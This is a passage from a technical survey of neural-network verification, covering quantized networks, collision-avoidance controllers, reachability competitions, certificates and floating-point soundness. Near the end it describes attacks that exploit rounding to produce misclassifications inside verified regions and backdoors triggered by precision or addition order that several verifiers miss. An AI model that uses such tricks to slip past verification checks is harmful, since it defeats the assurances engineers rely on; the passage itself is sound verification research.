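Henzinger and colleagues used interval arithmetic to simplify the formula before solving it. If x1 lies between 6 and 14 and x2 between 0 and 6, s lies between −66 and 126 and fits in eight bits. The value t is then at most 7, so the upper limit of 63 never applies and the branch that applies it can be deleted. They also removed repeated work, for instance by computing 6x as 3x shifted one bit to the left.

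In tests on handwritten digits with a 6-bit network of about 52,000 parameters, the new method solved all 99 problems when each pixel could change by one step, and 54 of 97 when it could change by four. The best earlier method solved 92 and 1, respectively. The median time on the problems each method solved fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the gain came from the interval analysis. Without it, the number of solved problems fell from 318 to 107, while turning off the removal of repeated work lowered it only to 316.

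### Integer programming

Zhang and colleagues' tool, QVIP, encodes the same networks as integer linear programs. It gives each neuron one binary variable for each possible output value and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1. Two inequalities force s/16 to lie in the interval that rounds to the chosen value. The neuron above would need 64 variables, but the narrower input ranges reduce this to nine.

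Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' method on 6-bit digit classifiers. Each tool ran on a single thread with a two-hour limit per problem. The table shows the share of problems each tool solved.

| Hidden neurons | Change per pixel | Henzinger and colleagues | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% |
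| 64 + 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 64 + 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% |

On problems that both tools solved, QVIP was about a hundred times faster. But adding a second hidden layer of only 32 neurons made most of the harder problems time out. The paper describes QVIP as scaling to 894 neurons, but 784 of these are the pixels of the image.

QVIP also handled changes of up to 30 steps per pixel, but on the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons, no image was robust to such a large change, so the solver only had to find counterexamples. Problems were hardest when the permitted change was close to the largest the network could tolerate.

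A network with more bits can be easier to verify. For networks with 100 hidden neurons and changes of up to ten steps, QVIP solved 27.6 per cent of the problems at 6 bits. At 8 bits it solved all of them, in less than a second on average, although each neuron had up to four times as many possible values. The 8-bit network was more robust, so a change of ten steps was further from the largest change it could tolerate.

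### Checking the program itself

A network running on a device is a program, so a software model checker can also check its source code. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) write P as an assumption at the start of the program and R as an assertion at the end. The model checker then turns the code into a formula, as in bounded model checking. A feedforward network's loops have a fixed length, so a search that unrolls them completely and finds no violation is a full proof.

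This approach also works for networks that don't use ReLU. In low-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid neuron has finitely many possible inputs, so Sena and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a lookup table. Their 52 test cases included classifying iris flowers and recognising images, and they report that the method can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

FANNet, a tool from 2020, describes the network as a transition system and passes it to nuXmv, a symbolic model checker. The description leaves the noise on each input open, and nuXmv searches for noise that changes the predicted class. FANNet's developers used it on a small network that diagnoses leukaemia from gene activity.

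*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proposes verifying networks on different hardware, using machines that search for the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting two-state elements. It names QVIP as an exact method for low-bit networks on ordinary computers, but argues that tree searches on such computers face severe bottlenecks as networks get deeper and wider.

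### More bits can break a property

In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner rounded networks after training and found that adding bits could make a robust network non-robust, or the reverse. A network's robustness therefore does not steadily approach that of its real-valued original as the number of bits increases.

A network with a single weight shows why. It computes y = w·x with w = 1/3 and raises an alarm if y exceeds 0.35. The property is that no x between 0 and 1 raises the alarm. In exact arithmetic the largest output is about 0.333, so the property holds. Now suppose the program rounds w to the nearest value with a given number of binary digits after the point:

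| Digits after the point | Rounded weight | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | fails |
| 2 | 0.25 | holds |
| 3 | 0.375 | fails |
| 4 | 0.3125 | holds |
| 5 | 0.34375 | holds |

Going from two digits to three breaks the property, because the rounded weight moves from below 1/3 to above it. With more than five digits, the property holds, because the rounding error is smaller than the gap between 1/3 and 0.35. If the alarm threshold were exactly 1/3, there would be no gap, and the property would fail for every odd number of digits and hold for every even number.

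The number of bits does not even determine the answer by itself. Sena and colleagues give the example

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2),

with the requirement that the output be at least 2.7 at the point (0.749, 0.498). In exact arithmetic the output is 2.745. If the program keeps six binary digits after the point and cuts off the rest, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, the output is 2.6875, and the requirement fails. If the program rounds to the nearest value instead, the inputs become 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is 2.75.

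A proof about the real-valued network therefore doesn't apply to a quantized version, and a proof for six bits doesn't apply to eight. An engineer can verify each version separately, or bound the difference between the two networks and show that it is smaller than the margin of the original proof. In the one-weight example, the rounding error is at most half the value of the last digit, and this bound proves the property for five digits or more. The property also holds for two and four digits, but the bound is too loose to prove it there.

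Zhang and colleagues saw a steadier improvement in networks trained with the rounding already in place. The average change an image could tolerate rose from 5 steps at 4 bits to 9 at 6 bits, although accuracy barely changed. QVIP finished on only 59 of 100 images at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits, and the averages exclude the rest.

### NP or PSPACE

Henzinger and colleagues proposed a theoretical reason why quantized networks were slow to verify. They proved that verification is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula. This seems to contradict a simple argument that verification is in NP. A counterexample for an 8-bit network with 784 inputs takes only 6,272 bits, and a computer can quickly run the network on it and check the output.

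The two results measure the size of the problem differently. In the PSPACE proof, the number of bits per value is part of the problem and is written in binary. A width of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 31 decimal digits to write down, but a single input of that width has about 10³⁰ bits, so no computer could write out a counterexample of that width in polynomial time.

The proof uses these enormous numbers to store truth tables. It starts from quantified Boolean formulas, and deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For example, "for every u there is an e that differs from u" is true because e can always take the opposite value.

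In the corresponding network, u becomes the constant 01, which lists its two possible values. The free input e has two bits, which give its value when u is 0 and when u is 1. The specification requires e to differ from 01 in both positions, so e = 10 satisfies it.

In the formula "there is an e that differs from every u", e must be the same for both values of u. The network therefore copies one bit of e into both positions, so e can only be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so the formula is false. With k "for every" variables, each number has 2^k bits, and one bitwise operation checks all 2^k cases.

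*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows which of these assumptions matter. Linear conditions are inequalities like those in earlier sections, while bit-vector conditions can also refer to individual bits.

| What the verifier receives | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A network that is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
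| An exact network, and a fixed-point width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An exact network, and a floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An exact network, and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. When a network is already quantized, its weights are written out at full width, so an input cannot be exponentially longer than the network's description, and the simple argument that the problem is in NP works.

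Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to the networks, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specifications. Judging by the table, the difficulty appears to require both, along with a bit width written in binary. A bitwise formula treats each position separately, so deciding one on its own stays in NP even when the numbers are exponentially long. The network's shifts connect the positions, so the network can copy parts of a truth table.

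For an ordinary 8-bit network, verification is therefore in the same complexity class as over the real numbers. The PSPACE result doesn't explain why the early tools were slow. A more likely reason is that they could not use the linear methods that work well on ordinary ReLU networks.

To show that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE, Alsmann and colleagues describe a machine that reads the numbers one bit at a time from right to left, as in addition by hand. It stores its position, the carries, rounding information, and which neurons are active. There are exponentially many states, but each has a short description. A counterexample exists if the machine can reach an accepting state. With floating-point numbers, the machine must align numbers with very different exponents before adding them, which might require storing exponentially many bits.

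Symbolic model checkers solve the same kind of reachability problem. Deciding whether a circuit with n bits of state can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because a search can guess one move at a time and keep only the current state and a count of the moves. The problem is PSPACE-hard because a circuit can carry out one step of any computation that uses polynomial memory, so predicting the computation's outcome can be reduced to deciding reachability.

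A counterexample for a network without memory is a single input, which is short and quick to check. In a system with n bits of memory, even the shortest run to a bad state can take nearly 2^n moves, as with the 50-bit counter. Nobody knows a general way to replace such a run with a short certificate.

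## Networks that control a system over time

A network without memory can still be part of a system whose current state depends on the network's past outputs. An aircraft's position, for example, depends on every advisory the pilot has followed so far. Engineers call such a system a closed loop because the network's output changes the state that determines its next input.

Single-step properties leave out most of what happens in a closed loop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls proofs of such properties step-wise because they cover only the action chosen in one state. For example, proving the head-on rule for ACAS Xu does not establish how far the required turn moves the aircraft or whether the next advisory reverses that turn.

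A series of advisories can be dangerous even if each one suits the aircraft's positions when it is issued. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes how this can happen in VerticalCAS, an open-source system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Suppose an intruder is just above and the pilot takes three seconds to react. The system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb and rises past the intruder. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. The aircraft may stay at the intruder's height until they collide. Julian and Kochenderfer could prove the system safe with this delay only after adding a rule against reversing an advisory twice.

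### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They counted any approach to within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, as a collision. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these assumptions.

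Like Jia and Rinard, they rounded values before running the network, but they rounded the state of the encounter (relative position on a flat map, heading and both speeds) instead of the network's inputs. For a fixed rate of turn, the positions and velocities one second ago are a linear function of the current ones, so a program can trace a flat-sided region of states backwards in time exactly.

The search has four steps:

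1. Divide all the collision states into cells, and pair each cell with each advisory that could have led to it.
2. For each pair, compute the region of states one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every rounded state in that region, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Keep the states where the network issues the advisory from step 1.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If one of them lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. If no states remain, no encounter leads to that cell.

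With cells measuring 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, there were 1,267,200 cases to check. This is the product of four positions, 11 speeds for the own aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, five advisories, and two possibilities for whether the vertical separation is changing. Searching backwards from the collision zone keeps this number down because the zone takes only four position cells, while the system's whole operating range would take about 46,000.

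The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but does not get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range for that angle.

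The second encounter also shows a weakness of the usual measure of effectiveness, which compares the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total while causing some new collisions.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with no vertical separation and found about one collision per 88,000 encounters. In another 150 million, where the aircraft were losing vertical separation, they found about one per 21 million. The own aircraft flew no faster than 453 feet per second in any of the simulated collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

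The search could prove safety for a restricted system. With smaller cells and the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. This proof applies to the rounded system and considers only whole seconds. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second, between checks. A proof for every moment would need larger regions that also cover this movement.

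### An earlier guarantee for fixed speeds

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved that a similar system, HorizontalCAS, avoids collisions forever. They divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million cells and used ReluVal to find which advisories the networks could issue in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

They then searched forwards from every cell at the time the system becomes active. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, they computed a box containing all the states that could follow one second later, and marked every cell the box touched. They also kept adding the cells at the edge of sensor range, since a new intruder could appear there at any time. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, and it contained no collision.

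The two studies do not contradict each other, because they concern different networks and very different assumptions.

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 125 hidden neurons each | 45, with 300 hidden neurons each |
| Speed of own aircraft | 200 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of intruder | 185 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
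| Function analysed | original networks | rounded networks, with collisions replayed on the originals |
| Result | safe | unsafe, but safe when rounded if the own aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more |

The results depend heavily on the fixed speeds. When Bak and Tran used the same two speeds with the larger ACAS Xu networks, their method proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, their method could no longer prove safety. It also could not prove safety with slightly different turn rates until they retrained the networks to issue advisories more often.

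The 2019 proof covers the time between checks. It guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet at each whole second, and at these speeds the aircraft can close at most 385 feet per second. Between checks, the separation can therefore fall at most 193 feet below that minimum and still return to it by the next second.

However, this method cannot prove that a system is unsafe. It treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so it may find a route to a collision that no real encounter follows.

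### Propagating sets of states forwards

Verifiers can also work without a fixed grid of cells. They start with a set of initial states, compute a region that encloses every possible state after one step, and continue from that region. Any error in one enclosure carries over to the next.

Suppose a neural network controller is meant to bring a number x to 0. It outputs u = 0.5·x, and the next state is x − u, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so it bounds the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bounds are about −58 and 58, although x is within 0.001 of 0.

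Better methods track how u depends on x, but they still add some error at each non-linear operation. The ARCH competition tests such tools every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, or 23 instances if variants are counted separately. The benchmarks include a car that must keep its distance, a pendulum and a small drone.

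| Tool | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CORA | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 8 |

The fourth tool, immrax, produced results for six instances. It models the network as responding continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The single-pendulum controller fails under that assumption, but the other three tools proved that it works when it acts every 0.05 seconds.

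No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, whose speed limit is a non-linear function of position. The full cart-pole benchmark, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart, was also too hard. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so a verifier has to follow 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after reducing the range of each of the four initial values to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the initial set's volume.

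The drone has 12 state variables. CORA proved the drone's property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. Verification time also depends on how the controller was trained. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on single states and two seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

These problems are still small. No network has more than a thousand neurons, the longest time limit is 40 seconds, and many of the initial sets are tiny. For example, the car that must keep its distance starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2. The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

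*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, applies branch and bound to the whole control loop. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, builds a single graph containing a copy of the network and the physical model for each time step. It can then bound a late state directly in terms of the initial one, which preserves dependencies that step-by-step enclosures lose. CLIPPER can split the range of a neuron's input or a state variable at any step. In a test with a fixed number of splits, allowing splits at later steps made the final regions 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

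The evaluation used discrete-time versions of the 2025 ARCH benchmarks. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, and CORA, the next best, solved eight. For the four instances whose properties are false, "solved" only means that the tool computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties and was inconclusive on the other two, the drone and the docking spacecraft. It was faster than CORA on the car benchmark (0.5 seconds against 60) but slower on the harder navigation task (865 seconds against 265). A likely reason for the slower result is that CLIPPER reports each set as a box aligned with the axes, which fits badly when the set rotates. A square turned by 45 degrees, for example, needs a box with twice its area.

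### Model checking a learned policy

If a system has finitely many states, one can build the transition system it follows under a particular network's control and model-check it. In reinforcement learning, a network that chooses actions is called a policy. Its environment is often modeled as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Fixing the policy leaves no choice of action, so the process becomes a Markov chain.

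*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that builds this chain. The tool starts from the initial state, runs the network to find the chosen action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of the event of interest. Because COOL-MC only runs the network, it works with any architecture.

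For example, in a simplified medical model, treatment A leads from the first state to recovery with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to death with probability 0.6 and to the second state with probability 0.4. From the second state, patients recover with probability 0.8. A policy that chooses A therefore gives a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, while one that chooses B gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

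Fixing the policy can remove most of the states. In a taxi problem, it reduced 8,576 states to 252. In a benchmark where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the number fell only from 1,077,628 to 1,000,000. The number of transitions fell more, from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough for the model checker Storm to run on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Building the Markov chain took 52 minutes and checking it took four.

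There are a million states because three objects each have two coordinates with ten possible values. The model checking failed on a 12 × 12 grid, which has 12⁶ (about three million) states. Adding a third obstacle to the original 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to a model of intensive care based on about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model, but further analysis showed that it relied mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition. The computed probabilities are exact for the model, but whether they hold for real patients depends on how well the records represent those patients.

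When there are too many states to list, predicate abstraction groups them by the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "is the tank empty?". A model checker then explores the moves the policy can make between groups. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Vinzent and colleagues applied this method to planning problems. Their version takes the policy into account. It did better than standard predicate abstraction and worked on more problems than listing the states or bounded model checking. But a person has to supply the questions, and most of the optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

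Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute the lowest and highest probability of each action over a region of states and build an abstract model from these ranges. They extend the model for a chosen number of steps, so the result covers only those steps.

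### Certificates that hold for all time

A certificate replaces the search through time with a condition on single steps. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the network is in control. A barrier certificate is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

These conditions imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state. By condition 1, B is at most 0 at the start. By condition 3, if B is at most 0 at one step, it is also at most 0 at the next, so by induction it is at most 0 at every step. By condition 2, B is positive in every unsafe state. The states where B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant that ordinary induction can prove, like those that IC3 looks for.

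For the controller that halves x, suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets the first two conditions. For the third, a verifier has to show that |x − u| ≤ 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic alone gives a bound of 1.5, but splitting the range of x at 0 lowers it to 1. When x is between 0 and 1, u is between 0 and 0.5, so the next state is between −0.5 and 1. The other half is symmetrical. This proves that the system is safe at every step, whereas the step-by-step intervals would have reached 2.25, an unsafe value, after two steps.

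A Lyapunov function proves convergence in a similar way. This function V is 0 at the target, is positive elsewhere, and satisfies V(g(x)) ≤ c·V(x) for some fixed c below 1. After t steps, V is at most cᵗ times its initial value, so it tends to 0. In the example, V(x) = |x| works with c = 0.5.

A network verifier can check these conditions because they have the form of ordinary properties. The controller, the rule for the next state and the certificate together form one function, which takes x and outputs B(x) and B(g(x)). If the rule is piecewise linear and B is a ReLU network, the combined function is a ReLU network. Condition 3 then requires that for every x in a region, B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(g(x)) ≤ 0. The region must contain every state where B(x) ≤ 0, or a run could enter states that the verifier never checked.

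The annual competition for network verifiers includes a benchmark of this kind called cersyve, which comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024). According to Kaulen and colleagues, it covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, each with one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. The verifier must check conditions 2 and 3 over the whole bounded state space. The 2024 paper used mixed-integer programming to verify certificates for all nine tasks. For a robot dog, a second network replaces the physical model, so the proof's reliability depends on how accurately that network predicts the robot's behavior.

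Finding a certificate is often the hard part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop in which one program trains a network to satisfy the conditions on sample states, and a solver searches all states for a violation. Any violation is added to the training data, and the loop repeats. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) describes training the controller and the certificate together. A violation of condition 3 does not prove that the system is unsafe, because that state may be unreachable or a different certificate may work.

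Engineers can also start from a proof about the physical system. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes a method called VerSAILLE that does this. The method starts with a set of permitted actions for each state, which a theorem prover has shown to be safe for all time. It derives a single-step property from this set, and any network that satisfies the property has the same guarantee. Its developers tested it on aircraft collision avoidance. The ACAS Xu rules of 2017 lack this link between a single step and long-term safety because they were based on intuition about good advice.

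*Vancomycert* also claims that tools which propagate sets forwards cannot give guarantees for unlimited time, because their errors accumulate. This is usually true, but Julian and Kochenderfer's proof is an exception. Their set of reachable cells stopped changing, so every later step would have given the same set. The union of the sets from all the steps contains every initial state and no collisions, and any state that can follow a state in the union is also in it. The union is therefore an invariant of the kind that a barrier certificate describes.

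The same idea extends to any property in linear temporal logic (LTL). In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe and colleagues use a small network as the certificate to verify hardware designs. As in ordinary LTL model checking, they combine the design with an automaton that accepts the runs violating the property. The network assigns each combined state a number that never rises along a run and falls by at least a fixed amount at every accepting state. If the number also has a lower limit, it can fall by that amount only finitely many times, so no run can visit accepting states infinitely often and the property holds.

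A solver checks this condition for every transition, and any transition that violates it is added to the training data. The paper reports that the method works very well on a large set of hardware benchmarks. The method does not avoid the worst case, since LTL model checking of hardware is PSPACE-complete. A large enough network could store a value for every state, but that would be practical only for toy examples.

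### How the costs grow

| Method | More state variables | Longer time | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagating sets forwards | moderate growth per step, but exponential if the initial set needs splitting | more steps, and errors that can grow exponentially | each step needs bounds for the whole network |
| Listing states or cells | exponential growth in their number | no added cost once the search adds nothing new | time per run grows roughly with the number of weights |
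| Checking a certificate | exponential in the worst case | no effect | exponential in the worst case |

If each of the drone's 12 variables is limited to ten values, a program that lists the states would have to store up to 10¹² of them. Running the network on all of those would take more than 11 days at a million states per second. CORA could handle the drone because it followed one region for five seconds instead of covering the whole state space.

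The computation needed for backward search also grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it depends on how many states lead to a collision. This is why Bak and Tran could in principle cover the full range of speeds. Backward search works less well if a large part of the state space is unsafe, or if many different runs lead to the same unsafe state.

Network size matters least for methods that only run the network. Bak and Tran could use much larger networks with little change to their program, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer had to run a verifier on every cell. Checking a certificate is a larger problem than verifying the controller alone, because the verifier must also analyse the physical model and the certificate. But it analyses only one step, instead of the 500 needed for the pole on the cart.

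## When the proof and the deployed program use different arithmetic

Most complete verifiers prove theorems about real numbers, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. The verifier usually computes in floating point too, so rounding can also cause errors in the proof. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore needs to know whether the theorem is true and whether the program computes the function that the theorem describes.

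### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, double precision can represent only even numbers. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it to 2⁵³. Adding from left to right therefore gives

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0,

while the same three numbers in another order give

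2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

The precision matters as well. From left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

The effect is tiny with everyday numbers. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out as 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the program adds first. But a network has many neurons, each adding many products. There are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers two at a time, and the programmer usually leaves the choice to a software library.

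### Counterexamples inside verified regions

Earlier studies had caught Reluplex and MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, giving occasional wrong answers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such errors systematically. MIPVerify's solver worked in double precision, and the image classifiers ran in single precision. The attack has three steps:

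1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove local robustness. If the image were darker by another ten-millionth, the proof would fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted input where the correct label has the smallest lead over the others.
3. Change that input at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, keep any change that reduces the lead in the actual program, and repeat.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the program misclassified an image from a region that MIPVerify had declared free of counterexamples. The attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, but in only 8 of 64 with matrix multiplication on a graphics processor.

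The darkened images are artificial because the attack selects them to be at the limit of what the verifier can prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

Loose bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. An exact verifier, by contrast, can prove a property that holds by such a tiny margin that the slightest rounding error breaks it.

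That protection disappears if an attacker can also choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two output scores. In exact arithmetic, the first is 0 throughout the input region and the second is always 10⁻⁷, and CROWN correctly proved that the second is always higher. But in all five implementations, they found inputs where rounding errors raised the first score above 10⁻⁷. A further layer could multiply both scores by ten million to make them look normal.

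Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999 does not guarantee that the deployed program is robust, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. The margin is still a sensible precaution for engineers who trained the network themselves and have no reason to distrust it.

Errors can also arise inside the verifier's solver. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) presents a network built to exploit them. When other researchers tried that network on eight verifier configurations in 2025, it fooled three, all of which relied on numerical optimisation. It did not fool the verifiers that used only bound propagation, with or without branch and bound.

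### True theorems about the wrong function

Those 2025 tests come from *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, which is mainly about verifiers that make no numerical mistakes. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-valued network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

To separate the two, they planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. One neuron receives constant inputs and adds up weights such as 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, so its output depends on the precision or the order of addition. One of the possible outputs changes the network's predictions. When the backdoor is active, accuracy on test images falls from 98.11 per cent to 0.11 per cent.

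Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, were run on the first 100 test images. None of the configurations detected a backdoor that responds to a precision other than the verifier's own. For backdoors that respond to the order of addition, detection depended on the sum. All ten configurations detected the easiest version, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest.

The verifiers missed these backdoors even though several of them use outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A shortened version of the hardest sum shows why this is not enough:

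1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.

When the verifier adds the numbers from left to right, it can store every intermediate result exactly, so its range is 2 to 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 0. If the verifier had also started with 2⁵³, outward rounding would have given a range of 0 to 4, which includes both 0 and 2.

Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding always encloses the exact sum, and that it encloses the program's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the program. If the order is unknown, the lowest result over all orders is a valid lower bound, but they suspect that finding an order that gives this result is NP-hard. Sorting the numbers by size does not always give such an order.

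These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the tests do not measure how often an ordinary network violates a verified property. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware settings the team tried. The results matter most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

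Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on the machine where a tool found them but not on the organisers' machine. They therefore scored the tools twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The table gives the number of incorrect answers or missing counterexamples in the main track under each rule.

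| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule. All the additional errors were claims of a proof that had earned points under the stricter rule. SobolBox has so many because it infers output ranges from samples, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound.

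A tolerance changes the property, so it can make a correct proof look wrong. In the two-neuron example, y ≤ 2 holds everywhere in the square, but the output at (1, 1) is exactly 2. A rule that accepts points that almost violate the bound would count this one as a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. The submitted input must satisfy P exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. If the output violates R exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool's claim of a proof. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of violating R, the organisers do not penalise the tool that submitted the counterexample, but they also do not use the counterexample against other tools.

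This is a reasonable compromise, although two contradictory answers can now both go unpenalised. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit could be valid in one version and invalid in another. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, but the organisers acknowledge that it does not establish what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the 2026 main track: Agate 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. These totals combine false claims with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure unsoundness. Agate's developer traced many of its penalties to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Agate received 661 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, where 662 properties are false, so it had probably found nearly all the violations.

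Falsely claiming a proof is the more serious error, because it gives an engineer a reason to stop looking for counterexamples. The competition can detect a false claim only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designer already knows the answer.

### Enumeration on real hardware

Jia and Rinard point out that checking every input on the target implementation accounts for the program's rounding errors. But the result is reliable only if each input gives the same output in use as it did in the check, and on a graphics processor it may not.

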